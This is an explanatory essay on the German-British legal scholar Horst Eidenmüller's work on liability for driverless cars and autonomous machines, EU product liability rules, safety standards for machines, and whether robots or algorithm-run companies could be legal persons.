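# Horst Eidenmüller on robot liability, legal personhood and the law of humans

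## Eidenmüller's career, writings and basic concepts

Horst Eidenmüller is a German scholar of private law, the branch of law that covers contracts, accidents, property and companies. He has held a chair in commercial law at the University of Oxford since 2015, and since 2016 he has written on how the law should treat machines that learn and act on their own, and the people who deal with them. He asks who pays when a driverless car injures a pedestrian, whether a machine could own property or decide a dispute between two companies, and what protection consumers need against sellers whose software predicts their habits. His answers draw on economics and moral philosophy, which sometimes support different conclusions.

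### Career

Eidenmüller took a master's degree in law (LL.M.) at Cambridge in 1989 and a doctorate at Munich in 1994, according to the University of Oxford's profile page *Horst Eidenmüller*. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists work for the management consultancy McKinsey in 1991 and 1992. He completed his habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of a future professor, in 1998, and taught at Münster from 1999 to 2003. He then held the Munich chair for private law and German, European and international company law until 2014; the Munich Center for Dispute Resolution's page *Horst Eidenmüller* gives the same dates. On 1 January 2015 he took up the Oxford chair and a professorial fellowship at St Hugh's College.

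Since 1995 he has also acted as an arbitrator, who gives a binding decision, in more than 40 commercial disputes, and as a mediator, who helps the parties settle, in more than 60. He therefore writes from experience when he asks whether software could arbitrate or negotiate. In an interview with the University of Oxford, he said that most of his research concerns how humans behave in disputes and how far they act rationally.

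### Efficiency as a legal principle

His doctoral thesis, *Effizienz als Rechtsprinzip* ("Efficiency as a Legal Principle", 1995), examines the economic analysis of law, a school that was already mainstream in American law faculties but that many German lawyers regarded with hostility. He reduces the school's programme to three claims: people respond to legal rules as rational maximisers, so that a fine or an award of damages works like a price; the effects of a rule are good if they raise the wealth of society and bad if they lower it; and courts, as well as legislatures, should decide accordingly. The claim that efficiency should be the law's only ultimate goal angered critics. Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott, for example, accepted legal certainty as a goal in their leading German textbook only so far as it served efficiency.

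Twenty years later he reissued the text unchanged. In a new preface to *Effizienz als Rechtsprinzip*, Eidenmüller (2015) restates his verdict that the programme is clear and comprehensive, but that its yardstick is hard to apply and philosophically doubtful, and that the law must not follow it alone.

His example of clean air shows the difficulty of applying it. People tend to value what they own more highly than what they do not. Suppose that residents would pay €6 million to obtain clean air but would demand €12 million to give it up, and that a factory gains €10 million by polluting. Pollution is then inefficient if the residents hold the right to clean air, because 12 is more than 10, but efficient if the factory holds the right to pollute, because 6 is less than 10. The calculation therefore presupposes who should have the right, which is the question it was meant to settle.

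Distribution is another problem. Economists commonly use the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers from their gains, even if they never do. The thesis has a chapter on distributive justice and also discusses the old complaint that a theory of maximum utility has trouble explaining why individuals have rights at all.

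He still thinks economics has a place in law, mainly in legislation, where someone has to forecast the effects of a rule, and less in European courts. He writes in the preface that economic theory and data can inform the debate about what the law ought to be but cannot replace it. He also accepts that the law may protect people from their own choices where this enlarges their freedom or guards attributes of the person that nobody may sign away.

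Eidenmüller's later work on machines takes up much of his thesis. In a 2019 article, he criticises a purely economic approach to AI under the headings of the limits of the calculation, distributive justice and fundamental human rights, all of which the thesis also covers. Machines are new to the analysis. An economist in the 1990s could take for granted that the welfare to be maximised was human welfare and that humans would do most of the work of producing it.

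### The writings on AI from 2016 to 2026

Eidenmüller's talks and writings on these subjects begin in 2016 with a talk on liability in a BMW series and his Oxford inaugural lecture on 9 June. The titles and dates up to January 2024 come from his *List of Publications*. *The Rise of Robots and the Law of Humans* (2017) deals with self-driving cars and the legal status of robots. *Down by Algorithms?* (2019), written with the Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner, concerns sellers who use data against their customers, and *Machine Performance and Human Failure* (2019) concerns the safety that the law should demand of machines. *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), with the Oxford company lawyer John Armour, discusses firms run by algorithms, and *What Is an Arbitration?* (2020), with the lawyer Faidon Varesis, discusses machine arbitrators. *Digital Dispute Resolution* (2021), again with Wagner,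 covers the private settlement of disputes by software, and *Why Personalized Law?* (2022) discusses rules tailored to individuals. *Expanding the Shadow of the Law*, with Kathrin Eidenmüller and McLaughlin, presents an empirical study, carried out in 2022 and 2023, on the design of courts for business disputes. The University of Oxford's news pages list later work: a blog post on facing an AI negotiator (October 2024), a piece headlined with the claim that "Big AI" should pay universities (December 2025), a co-written post on dispute resolution by blockchain (June 2026) and a contribution on AI in contract negotiation (October 2026).

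Over the decade his attention has moved from accidents towards bargaining and disputes, which is where his practical experience lies.

### *Law by Algorithm*

Most of the earlier articles are easiest to find in Eidenmüller and Wagner's *Law by Algorithm* (2021). Seven of its ten chapters are reprints, with updated references and no substantive changes. Chapters 1, 7 and 10 are new.

| Chapter | Subject | Author | Origin |
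|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Eidenmüller and Wagner | New |
| 2 | Robots and the "law of humans" | Eidenmüller | Article, 2017 |
| 3 | Safety rules for autonomous machines | Eidenmüller | Article, 2019 |
| 4 | Algorithms and consumers | Eidenmüller and Wagner | Article, 2019 |
| 5 | Liability for robots | Wagner (inferred) | Reprint |
| 6 | Personhood for autonomous systems | Wagner (inferred) | Reprint |
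| 7 | The European Parliament's proposal on AI liability | Wagner (inferred) | New |
| 8 | AI and company law | Eidenmüller and Armour | Article, 2020 |
| 9 | Machine arbitrators | Eidenmüller and Varesis | Article, 2020 |
| 10 | Digital dispute resolution | Eidenmüller and Wagner | New |

The attribution of chapters 5 to 7 is a fairly safe inference. Eidenmüller's list of publications includes his joint work and even the new chapter 10, but not these three chapters. The preface thanks only Armour and Varesis as outside co-authors.

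Eidenmüller and Wagner approach liability differently, so it matters which of them wrote each part of the book. Passages on liability quoted as "Eidenmüller's view" will often be Wagner's. In the introduction, the two say that they differ, for example, on how useful or even necessary economic analysis is in thinking about robot liability. The chapters on legal status also show the difference. Eidenmüller bases his case against treating robots like humans on whether machines can think and on what it means to be human, whereas a heading in chapter 5 calls the liability of the robot itself "A Legal, not a Philosophical Question".

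The volume's unifying concern is distribution. Eidenmüller and Wagner argue that digital technology and AI could make societies much richer while the gains go to a few. Contracts could fit people's needs better and disputes could cost less, but they expect sophisticated firms to use the same tools to enrich themselves at consumers' expense. In their view this was already happening in 2021, and Amazon is their recurring example. They think antitrust law is too crude and takes effect too late, after a firm has become dominant, so they look for earlier protection in ordinary private law. In a post for an Oxford conference in June 2022, also titled *Law by Algorithm*, Wagner lists such tools: duties to disclose, rights to withdraw from a contract, a choice between contractual options, and liability for harm.

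Eidenmüller and Wagner's *Law by Algorithm* has few substantial reviews. Eidenmüller lists only one, by Rollberg, in a 2022 issue of the *Zeitschrift für Konfliktmanagement*, a German journal on whose editorial board Eidenmüller sits. The European Corporate Governance Institute's page for the book has two short endorsements under the heading "Reviews", one of them by Armour, who co-wrote chapter 8. Eidenmüller lists fifteen reviews of his thesis on efficiency, *Effizienz als Rechtsprinzip*. One of the reviewers was Claus Ott, co-author of the textbook whose claim to exclusivity Eidenmüller attacked in the thesis. Ott called the thesis "brilliant and impressive", and the publisher still quotes him on its page for the thesis.

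### Chapter 10: disputes without a third party

Chapter 10 extends the worry about distribution to dispute settlement. Summarising the joint argument in *Digital Dispute Resolution*, Wagner (2021) predicts that parties will increasingly do without judges, and then without mediators and arbitrators. One route is the smart contract, a program that carries out the agreed steps automatically. For example, it can stop a leased car from starting once an instalment is overdue. Another is the complaints system of a large online seller, in which the seller's own software decides whether the customer gets a refund. Eidenmüller and Wagner call this "dispute resolution by contract".

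They expect large savings and expect big companies to take most of them. The harm is hard to police because the loser may never notice it. A customer who receives a settlement offer computed by an algorithm cannot check whether it is fair, and consumer protection rules lose their force if software bypasses them without regulators noticing. They therefore think the rule of law is at stake. As a last resort, they would not rule out "govcontracts", transactions that run on state-controlled digital infrastructure, by analogy with digital currencies issued by governments.

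They concede that this would be radical, since contracts, unlike money, have always been a private matter in market economies. The remedy would also replace concentrated private power with concentrated public power, and the summary does not explain what would restrain the state. Nor do the data fully support their diagnosis. In their own heading on complaint handling, they describe the empirical evidence as anecdotal, and Wagner gave no figures when he forecast in 2022 that digitization would shift dispute resolution dramatically from public courts to private suppliers.

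### Basic concepts

Eidenmüller uses "robot" to mean AI with a body, which senses its surroundings, decides by algorithm and acts. A self-driving car, for example, detects a pedestrian, computes a path and brakes. "Autonomous machine" is the wider term and includes software with no body, such as a program that sets prices. Because such systems learn from new data, their makers cannot fully foresee what they will do.

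His most ambitious concept is the "deep normative structure" of a society, the basic moral outlook built into its law. He holds that this outlook shapes the law of robots. Utilitarian law aims for the greatest total well-being, while Kantian law, based on Immanuel Kant's philosophy, gives every person a dignity that no gain to others can outweigh. Of the two, only utilitarian law could permit trials of a risky surgical robot on a few unwilling patients if enough later patients benefited. He concludes that if a society is utilitarian, it should treat smart robots like humans in the not-too-distant future.

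Actual legal systems are mixed, however. German law gives human dignity constitutional protection, yet the thesis on efficiency accepts cost-benefit reasoning as one way to work out how much care a person owes. A conclusion that begins "if the structure is utilitarian" is therefore hard to apply to any particular country.

Welfarism, a relative of utilitarianism used in economics, judges rules only by their effect on total well-being, in practice often measured as money benefits minus costs. A welfarist using this measure would approve a road toll that saves commuters €10 million worth of time and costs poorer drivers €6 million, because the total gain exceeds the loss, regardless of who bears it. Eidenmüller instead proposes what he calls a humanistic approach, which treats humans and machines as different in kind and limits the pursuit of welfare to protect human rights and fair distribution.

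"Regulatory competition" is rivalry between states to attract business with more favourable laws. For example, a German founder might register a company in England to avoid a minimum capital requirement at home. Eidenmüller studied this rivalry in European company and insolvency law as a fellow in Berlin in 2008 and 2009, according to the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's page *Horst Eidenmüller*. Much later, he asked which country might be the first to admit a machine arbitrator.

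Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Entities other than humans can have it, such as a limited company, which can own a warehouse, sign a lease and defend a lawsuit.

Under fault-based liability, a person must pay for harm caused by an accident only if he or she took less care than the law required. A careful driver whose tyre bursts without warning, for example, is not liable. American lawyers often express the required care using Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if B < p × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, p the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the size of the loss. If a €50 brake check would remove a 1 per cent risk of a €10,000 injury, the expected loss is €100, so skipping the check is negligent.

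Strict liability does not depend on whether the defendant was careless. In product liability law, the victim must still show that a defect caused the harm, but a manufacturer whose braking software was defective is liable even if it tested the software diligently.

Legal economists decide who should be liable by looking for the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. If an error makes 100,000 self-driving cars brake late, the manufacturer can correct it with one update, but the passengers cannot correct it. Making the manufacturer liable gives it a reason to issue that update.

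## Who should pay for accidents, and how safe machines must be

Eidenmüller first applies these ideas to road accidents. In *The Rise of Robots and the Law of Humans* (2017), he argues that rules must fit the particular robot and the setting in which it works, and that the law can regulate robots by refining existing legal categories, without a new branch of law. On this view, legislators need to know how each kind of robot will affect society at large and what it will do in single incidents.

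Driverless cars are Eidenmüller's test case. He relies on a forecast that they will make up about three quarters of the cars on the road within 20 to 25 years. Road accidents kill about 1.3 million people a year, and he attributes about 90 per cent of fatal accidents to human error and less than 1 per cent to technical defects, so he expects far fewer deaths. Elderly and disabled people would also travel more easily. But taxi and bus drivers would lose work, and a cyberattack on networked cars could cause a very large accident. There had already been smaller accidents in 2016, when a Google car hit a bus in California while changing lanes and a Tesla in self-driving mode hit a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The Tesla's sensors had apparently missed the lorry.

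### The candidates for liability

Eidenmüller sets current law aside and asks who should be liable for accidents if a legislator were starting from scratch. The options are nobody, the car manufacturer, the supplier of the car's AI, the owner and the car itself. The car could be liable only if it had legal personality, which he treats as a separate problem.

If nobody is liable, victims bear their own losses. Manufacturers then leave accident costs out of their prices and sell too many cars too cheaply. Eidenmüller adds that people would hesitate to buy or use such cars, which would partly offset the oversupply. But buyers' caution does little for pedestrians, who have no say in the purchase.

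Eidenmüller prefers strict liability for the car manufacturer, for three reasons. First, the manufacturer has the most control over the risk, because it knows the technology and can change it. He cites how quickly Google identified the cause when one of its cars collided with a bus. Second, strict liability spares courts from deciding how much care a manufacturer should take with a new and complex technology. Third, fault-based liability does nothing to limit the number of cars sold. Suppose a manufacturer takes every precaution a court could demand, and each of its cars still causes €500 of harm over its lifetime. Under fault-based liability, the manufacturer pays nothing and can ignore the €500 when it sets its price. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm, so the price rises by roughly €500, and people who value the car at less than its full cost to society do not buy it.

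Eidenmüller would let victims sue only the car manufacturer, even when an AI supplier's software caused the crash. He argues that causes are very hard to separate in such products, and that the manufacturer controls the whole system, including the parts it buys. He thinks the manufacturer is probably the cheapest cost avoider. It could then recover its loss from the supplier under their contract. Because a manufacturer might become insolvent, he would require it to buy product liability insurance.

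He also thought that the market was moving toward his position. In 2015 Volvo announced that it would take responsibility for its cars in self-driving mode, and he expected competitors to feel pressure to follow. But one company's promise is weak evidence of a trend, and a manufacturer that is confident in its cars can make such a promise cheaply while few are on the road.

### Owners and mileage

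Eidenmüller admits that his proposal leaves a gap, because the number of accidents depends partly on how much cars are used, and owners decide that. Suppose a driverless car causes 1 cent of expected accident costs per kilometre. A taxi driven 80,000 km a year then causes €800 of accident costs, and a private car driven 10,000 km causes €100. If a manufacturer sells equal numbers to both kinds of customer and spreads its liability costs evenly over the price, each owner pays the equivalent of €450 a year. The private owner subsidises the taxi firm by €350. Accident costs also give the firm no reason to cut empty trips, because it pays the same amount however far its taxis travel. A premium of 1 cent per kilometre would charge each owner for the expected accident costs of their own car.

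Eidenmüller suggests two remedies. Owners could share liability according to how they use their cars, or the law could tie the sale of a car to liability insurance, with a premium that depends on the manufacturer, the model and the owner's use. Manufacturers would still have a reason to improve their cars, because a poor safety record would raise their customers' premiums.

His model is "black box" insurance, in which a device records distance, speed, cornering, types of road and time of day. The owner of a driverless car no longer controls the speed or the cornering, so an insurer would mainly need the distance and perhaps the time and place. In 2018, Eidenmüller listed privacy among the reasons for caution about allowing driverless cars, but held that the choice of liability rule raised no such fundamental concern. His own insurance proposal can raise a privacy concern, because a record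 of times and places reveals someone's movements, unless the insurer uses only an odometer reading.

The gap disappears when a manufacturer runs its own taxi fleet, because the company that pays for accidents also decides how far the cars travel.

### What counts as a defect

A larger difficulty is that the victim must still prove a defect. Suppose a child runs out between parked cars and a driverless car brakes half a second too late. To decide whether the car was defective, a court must ask whether it should have braked sooner, and so whether better sensors or a lower speed would have been worth the added expense or delay. This is very close to the inquiry into proper care that Eidenmüller wanted to avoid.

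The need to find a defect also weakens his argument about the number of cars sold. If the court finds none, the child's family bears the loss and the car's price does not include it, just as under fault-based liability. The €500 in the earlier example is added to the price only if courts attribute every one of those accidents to a defect. Strict liability still helps in simpler cases, such as when software fails to do what its designers intended. It helps less with the accidents that make driverless cars a new problem, in which the software works as designed and someone is still hurt.

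Gerhard Wagner's chapter on robot liability in his book with Eidenmüller treats the manufacturer as the "best cost avoider" because technology moves control from users to manufacturers. It discusses the requirement of a defect separately from the burden of proof, and considers strict liability as a possible answer to the problem of proof. Wagner has proposed judging defects by the average performance of the whole system instead of by a single failure. Suppose a fleet causes 10 accidents over a distance in which human drivers would cause 40, but any attentive human would have avoided one of the 10. That accident looks like proof of a defect if a court considers it alone. Under Wagner's test, the fleet is safe, and the victim may get nothing from the manufacturer. The test avoids penalising a manufacturer just because its machines make different mistakes from humans, but it leaves more of the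 victims of a good system without compensation.

Wagner treats user liability as a supplement to product liability, which remains the default. He expects harder cases if "unbundling" spreads, where customers buy the hardware from one company and the software from another. A victim may then be unable to tell whose product failed. For such cases, Wagner (2018), in *Robot Liability*, describes an arrangement in which insurers pay the victim and bear the risk of recovering the money from the hardware manufacturer, the programmer or the user. He advises policy makers to concentrate on product liability until unbundling is common, because manufacturers design the algorithms that control the machines.

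Some countries already have liability rules that do not depend on a defect. German law makes the keeper of a car, usually its owner, liable for injuries that arise from its operation, and requires the keeper to insure. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The injured person is paid without having to prove anything about the software, and any dispute about defects is between two companies that can afford experts. An insurer can also charge by the kilometre. These schemes address both weaknesses in Eidenmüller's proposal, and in the 2017 paper he offers no separate argument against making the owner or the owner's insurer pay first.

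### The new European rules

Eidenmüller noted in 2017 that his solution largely matched the European Union's Product Liability Directive of 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces it for products that enter the market or first come into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", as does the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, but a correction in May 2026 changed the date to include 9 December itself. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

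The definition of a product now expressly includes software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product entered the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from software under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This fits Eidenmüller's argument from control, since a company that can correct a car remotely stays responsible for it.

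The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. Once the family in the example of the child had presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, they could demand relevant evidence, such as the car's data logs. If the manufacturer failed to disclose it, the court would presume a defect, as it would after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity still made proof excessively difficult, the court would presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, once the family showed that it was likely. The manufacturer could rebut each presumption. These rules make it easier to find out what the car did, but a judge must still decide how soon it should have braked.

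European law differs from Eidenmüller's design in other ways. He wanted the car manufacturer to be the only company that victims could sue, but under both directives the manufacturer of a defective component is also liable, which helps victims if the car manufacturer is insolvent. The new directive contains no duty to insure, although member states may use compensation schemes when the liable companies cannot pay. A company is also not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a good deal for machines that Eidenmüller describes as partly "unpredictable by design", and it brings back something like a test of fault.

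A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, also went no further than a proposal. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 to make claims based on fault easier to prove, for example against a business that used an AI system carelessly, and withdrew it in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. However, the AI Act mainly sets safety duties and does not give injured people a general claim for damages.

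Part of the dispute concerns who is liable for damage during testing. Jahangir notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that recent incidents with AI agents have raised this question. Under the new product liability rules, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so someone injured by a prototype may have to rely on national law. Eidenmüller's argument from control applies at least as strongly here, since only the developer controls a machine that is still being tested.

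### When to admit machines

Legislators must decide whether a machine is safe enough to use at all, as well as who pays after an accident. Eidenmüller discusses the safety question in *Machine Performance and Human Failure*, a 2018 post on the Oxford Law Blogs. He also asks whether good machines should raise the standard of care for humans and which liability rule should apply to the machines themselves. He compares humans with fully autonomous machines, though he concedes that partly autonomous ones may dominate for the foreseeable future.

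On a simple welfarist calculation, the law should allow a machine as soon as it is slightly safer than a human. By the same reasoning, the law should ban human driving if every journey by a human driver carries a higher expected harm from accidents than the same journey by machine, and a surgeon slightly less reliable than a machine should stop operating. In the reprint of the later article in Eidenmüller and Wagner's book, this part of the argument appears under the heading "A Welfarist Dystopia".

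Eidenmüller objects that the calculation is indeterminate because it omits things that are hard to measure, such as the joy of driving. Suppose accidents cost 99 with driverless cars and 100 with human drivers. If people's enjoyment of driving is worth 2, the net cost of human driving falls to 98, below that of driverless cars. He adds that driving might be less fun on a road full of driverless cars, so the value of the enjoyment also depends on how many of them the law allows.

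This objection is strong only while the two figures are close. If machines brought the cost of accidents down to 20, the enjoyment would have to be worth more than 80 to change the result. The objection also works better against banning human drivers than against admitting machines, since people who like driving can keep doing it after machines arrive. Many people do not like driving, and in 2017 Eidenmüller himself counted the time driverless cars would free as a benefit, noting that people spend on average more than four years of their lives driving.

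His second objection, which does not depend on measurement, is that individual rights limit the pursuit of welfare. With driverless cars, he mentions privacy, because the cars collect personal data, and the liberty of human drivers, who would have to adapt to machines as well as to other people. He calls it debatable whether allowing driverless cars on the road raises an issue of fundamental rights.

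In his 2019 article of the same title, *Machine Performance and Human Failure*, he calls his alternative the humanistic approach. It distinguishes between humans and machines, as he finds Western legal systems do, and he wants the law to protect humans despite their weaknesses and failures. He had explained in the post why this distinction permits stricter safety standards for machines: "We are necessarily surrounded by humans but not by machines". A society has to live with imperfect human drivers, but it chooses whether to add machines and may set demanding conditions first. He mentions a debate over whether driverless cars should be 10, 90 or 99.9 per cent safer than humans, and sees nothing wrong with requiring them to be much safer.

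The post does not discuss the people who would die while the machines were kept off the road. If cars that were 10 per cent safer replaced all human drivers, they would save about 130,000 lives a year at the death toll that Eidenmüller cites. Holding them back for five years, until they were 90 per cent safer, would therefore mean about 650,000 more deaths. The true figure would be much lower, because replacement would take decades, but not zero. Those who died would be humans with rights of their own, many of them pedestrians or passengers. A defender of delay could answer that a state is more responsible for deaths caused by machines it has licensed than for deaths it fails to prevent, although states license human drivers too.

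The case for a moderate margin of safety is stronger. An estimate that a new car is 10 per cent safer may be wrong, and a fault in shared software can affect a whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. But a welfarist can accept both points, and would lower the margin as evidence accumulated. The categorical difference between humans and machines explains why a society may treat them differently, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be, and on its own it seems too weak to justify waiting for cars that are 90 or 99.9 per cent safer. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a middle course. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

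### The care that humans owe

Good machines could also change what the law requires of people. On the welfarist view, using them becomes one of the precautions a careful person takes. Suppose a surgeon injures 3 per cent of patients and a machine 1 per cent, an injury costs €50,000, and the machine adds €100 to the price of an operation. The machine then prevents €1,000 of expected harm per operation for €100, so a surgeon who operates by hand is negligent under the Learned Hand formula. Liability makes human surgery too expensive even without a ban. The same would apply to driving, and Eidenmüller thinks it could eventually apply even to going out for a walk, if pedestrians had to be as alert as machines.

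Eidenmüller accepts a milder form of this process. New equipment already raises the standard of care for doctors, so that fewer doctors treat fewer patients but treat them better. He would stop raising the standard where meeting it is beyond human ability and people would have to give up activities central to their daily lives. This limit is reasonable, but if a human driver hits a cyclist whom a machine would have avoided, and the law excuses the driver, the cyclist bears the loss. Both are human, so a principle of protecting humans against machines gives no reason to favor either. Compulsory insurance that pays regardless of fault would protect both and fit his concern for fair distribution.

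Eidenmüller thinks strict liability for machines is right on either philosophy. An economist will favour it for the reasons he gave in 2017, and a Kantian probably has no firm view but might prefer it because it protects human safety. In medicine, where liability for malpractice usually depends on fault, he would make the owners of autonomous machines strictly liable if the machines take over the crucial parts of diagnosis or treatment. He does not explain why the owner should pay here when the manufacturer pays for cars. One possible reason is that a hospital, unlike most car owners, can test the machines it buys and decide which patients they treat.

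Different standards for humans and machines would also affect which of them a hospital used. Suppose a machine causes €500 of expected harm per patient and a doctor €1,000, but only a quarter of the doctor's harm results from negligence. Under strict liability for the machine and fault-based liability for the doctor, the hospital would expect to pay €500 per patient in damages with the machine and €250 with the doctor. It would save money by choosing the doctor, even though the doctor causes twice the expected harm. Eidenmüller sees nothing wrong in principle with holding humans and machines to different standards, and in this case the difference would keep doctors in work while exposing patients to more harm.

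## Whether a machine can be a legal person or an arbitrator

Eidenmüller included the car itself in his list of parties who might pay for a driverless car's accidents. The car would need legal personality to do so, and he thinks whether it should have that depends on a society's deep normative structure. If that structure is utilitarian, smart robots should soon be legal persons, with the power to own property and make contracts. He does not recommend this himself because he rejects the utilitarian premise, calling utilitarianism "a much disgraced legal philosophy".

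But people who aren't utilitarians may have other reasons for wanting robots to be legal persons, so rejecting the premise does not refute the conclusion. Eidenmüller therefore also needs independent arguments against legal personhood for robots, and he offers two.

### The utilitarian case

The utilitarian case for legal personhood starts from what smart machines do. A driverless car appears to act with a purpose, much as a human driver would. In *Robots' Legal Personality*, a shorter version of the argument on the Oxford Law Blogs, Eidenmüller adds that such machines seem to understand the consequences of their behaviour and to choose between actions. Because they are unpredictable, the law might also one day have to excuse the manufacturer and hold the car liable instead.

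People also tend to treat robots with human features as if they were human. If kicking a humanlike robot makes someone readier to kick a person, rights for robots would protect people indirectly. Companies are a precedent for giving legal personality to non-humans, and Roman law gave rights and duties to towns and associations. In nineteenth-century Germany, the jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny held that a company's personality is a fiction and Otto von Gierke held that a group is something real, but a robot seems no less real than a company.

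Legal personality would also make new sanctions possible. A court could detain or destroy a car or revoke its legal capacity, and the law could tie ownership of the car to liability insurance. As an example of detention, Eidenmüller cites a robot in an art installation that police seized in St. Gallen, Switzerland, after the robot bought ecstasy and a fake Hungarian passport on the dark web. They released it after three months.

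But the police could seize the Swiss robot even though it had no legal personality, just as they can seize a getaway car. Insurance does not require personality either. Eidenmüller's own proposal for driverless cars ties insurance to the sale and leaves the car as ordinary property. Many countries also punish cruelty to animals without making animals legal persons. Eidenmüller's version of the utilitarian case for personality does little to explain what it would add to these simpler measures.

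### Conforming to rules and following them

Eidenmüller's epistemological argument has three premises: only beings that understand what rights and duties mean can be legal persons, understanding takes more than handling symbols according to formal rules, and robots do nothing more than that. He concludes that robots can conform to rules but cannot follow them. A self-driving car that stops at every red light conforms to a rule, but it does not follow the rule as a driver does when she stops because she knows what the light requires of her.

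He relies on two American philosophers for his view of understanding. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and get sensible answers, yet the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Hubert Dreyfus argued that thinking depends on taking part in life and culture, and on know-how and common sense that nobody can write down as rules.

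The premise about legal personality looks false as it stands. A newborn child can inherit a house without understanding anything about ownership. German law separates the capacity to hold rights, which begins at birth, from the capacity to make binding contracts, which children under seven lack. Understanding matters for contracts, and parents act for their children until they have it. Companies are legal persons too, though they understand nothing beyond what the people in them understand. Eidenmüller could reply that infants belong to a species whose members normally come to understand. But then legal personality would depend on species membership, and the argument would become his other one, about what it means to be human.

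AI's progress since 2017 counts against Eidenmüller if he relies on Dreyfus, but not if he relies on Searle. Searle assumes that the man in his Chinese room gives perfect answers, so no machine's performance could refute him. Dreyfus's view is easier to test because he expected machines to fail at tasks that need common sense. The language models of 2026 interpret contracts and apply rules to unanticipated facts, and they learned to do so from examples, without anyone writing the common sense down. This weakens much of Dreyfus's evidence, though he may still be right about what understanding is.

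Eidenmüller remarked that robots are not active in hermeneutics, the interpretation of texts, and never will be. Of his claims, this one has held up least well. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, recounts in *Fabrication and Delegation* (2025) that an American appeals judge consulted ChatGPT in 2024 about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case. The remark can still be defended if only the judge counts as having interpreted anything, but it then no longer predicts any task at which a machine will fail.

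The disagreement depends on what it means to follow a rule. Eidenmüller rejects the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that people follow a rule if their behaviour matches that of their community. If Kripke is right, a sufficiently reliable machine might follow rules too.

### Dehumanising people

Eidenmüller's ontological argument is that a society's laws, and the rights they give its members, reflect what it believes lies at the heart of being human. He mentions freedom of speech and the disputes over abortion and same-sex marriage as examples. He concludes that the law should not give machines the same standing as people, because doing so would "dehumanize humans" even if the machines were smarter.

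This argument is most persuasive for the rights he picks as examples, such as freedom of speech, which would put a robot on a level with citizens. The power to hold a bank account or defend a lawsuit expresses much less, and companies have had it for centuries, which he accepts has not dehumanised anyone. He also does not say how the harm would come about. If he means that people would start to treat each other worse, his forecast competes with the utilitarian one that rights for robots would make people kinder. If he means that the law would express something false about humans, whatever the consequences, he will persuade only those who already think that legal personality expresses humanity.

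The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals and parts of the natural environment. Liebman (2026) collects the legislative histories of such "nonpersonhood statutes", finds a gap between legal theory and legislative practice, and describes personhood as an indeterminate and political concept.

### Companies without human directors

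Eidenmüller answers the precedent of companies by arguing that a company always acts through humans, who sit on its board and take the final decisions, "at least for the time being". Three years later, in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) discuss how this might change, with companies that run without any human director. They expect subsidiaries with a very narrow function to come first, and think little more than the technology of 2020 would be enough wherever company law does not require human directors. If algorithms then manage better than people, competition will push other companies to do without human directors too.

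Human directors who break the law or neglect their duties may have to pay for it personally. Without human directors that threat disappears, and a parent company could set up an automated subsidiary to avoid liability. Armour and Eidenmüller therefore propose that the founders declare that the algorithm pursues goals within a permitted range, and that the state wind up a company that strays outside it. The company would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable for its algorithm's unlawful acts, without the European defence for undiscoverable defects.

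They consider making shareholders pay as well, in proportion to their holdings. Someone who owned 10 per cent of a company that caused €20 million of harm would owe €2 million. But owners can conceal their ownership through chains of foreign companies, and compulsory insurance does not depend on finding them.

Armour and Eidenmüller do not oppose self-driving companies. They call the traditional case for requiring human directors weak, and they would let founders register a self-driving company as of right, with no official able to refuse it as socially undesirable. Such a company would own property, sign contracts and answer in court while an algorithm took every decision. Formally, the company rather than the algorithm would be the legal person, and humans might still own the shares. But Eidenmüller's reply in 2017 relied on companies acting through humans, and this one would not. To keep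 his position on robots, he would have to explain why legal personhood dehumanises people when a robot holds it directly but is acceptable when a robot holds it through a company.

### Wagner and the question of cost

Gerhard Wagner (2019) avoids these difficulties in *Robot, Inc.* by asking the narrower question of whether a robot could be a "liability subject", a party that owes damages. In one heading, he recommends "Pragmatism Rather Than Dogmatism". He argues that the law has discretion over whom it makes liable, so the effect on accident costs should determine the choice.

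Eidenmüller warns that manufacturers and users would push those costs onto victims. Suppose a delivery robot with €5,000 of its own injures a cyclist, who loses €200,000. If only the robot is liable, the cyclist bears €195,000 of the loss and the manufacturer has less reason to build a safer robot. The robot has no wish to keep its money, so the prospect of paying damages does not deter it. The law could require robots to have minimum assets or insurance, but then whoever funds the assets or pays the premiums bears the cost, much as if the law had made them directly liable. Legal personality might still help with unbundled products, because a victim could claim from the robot's own insurer.

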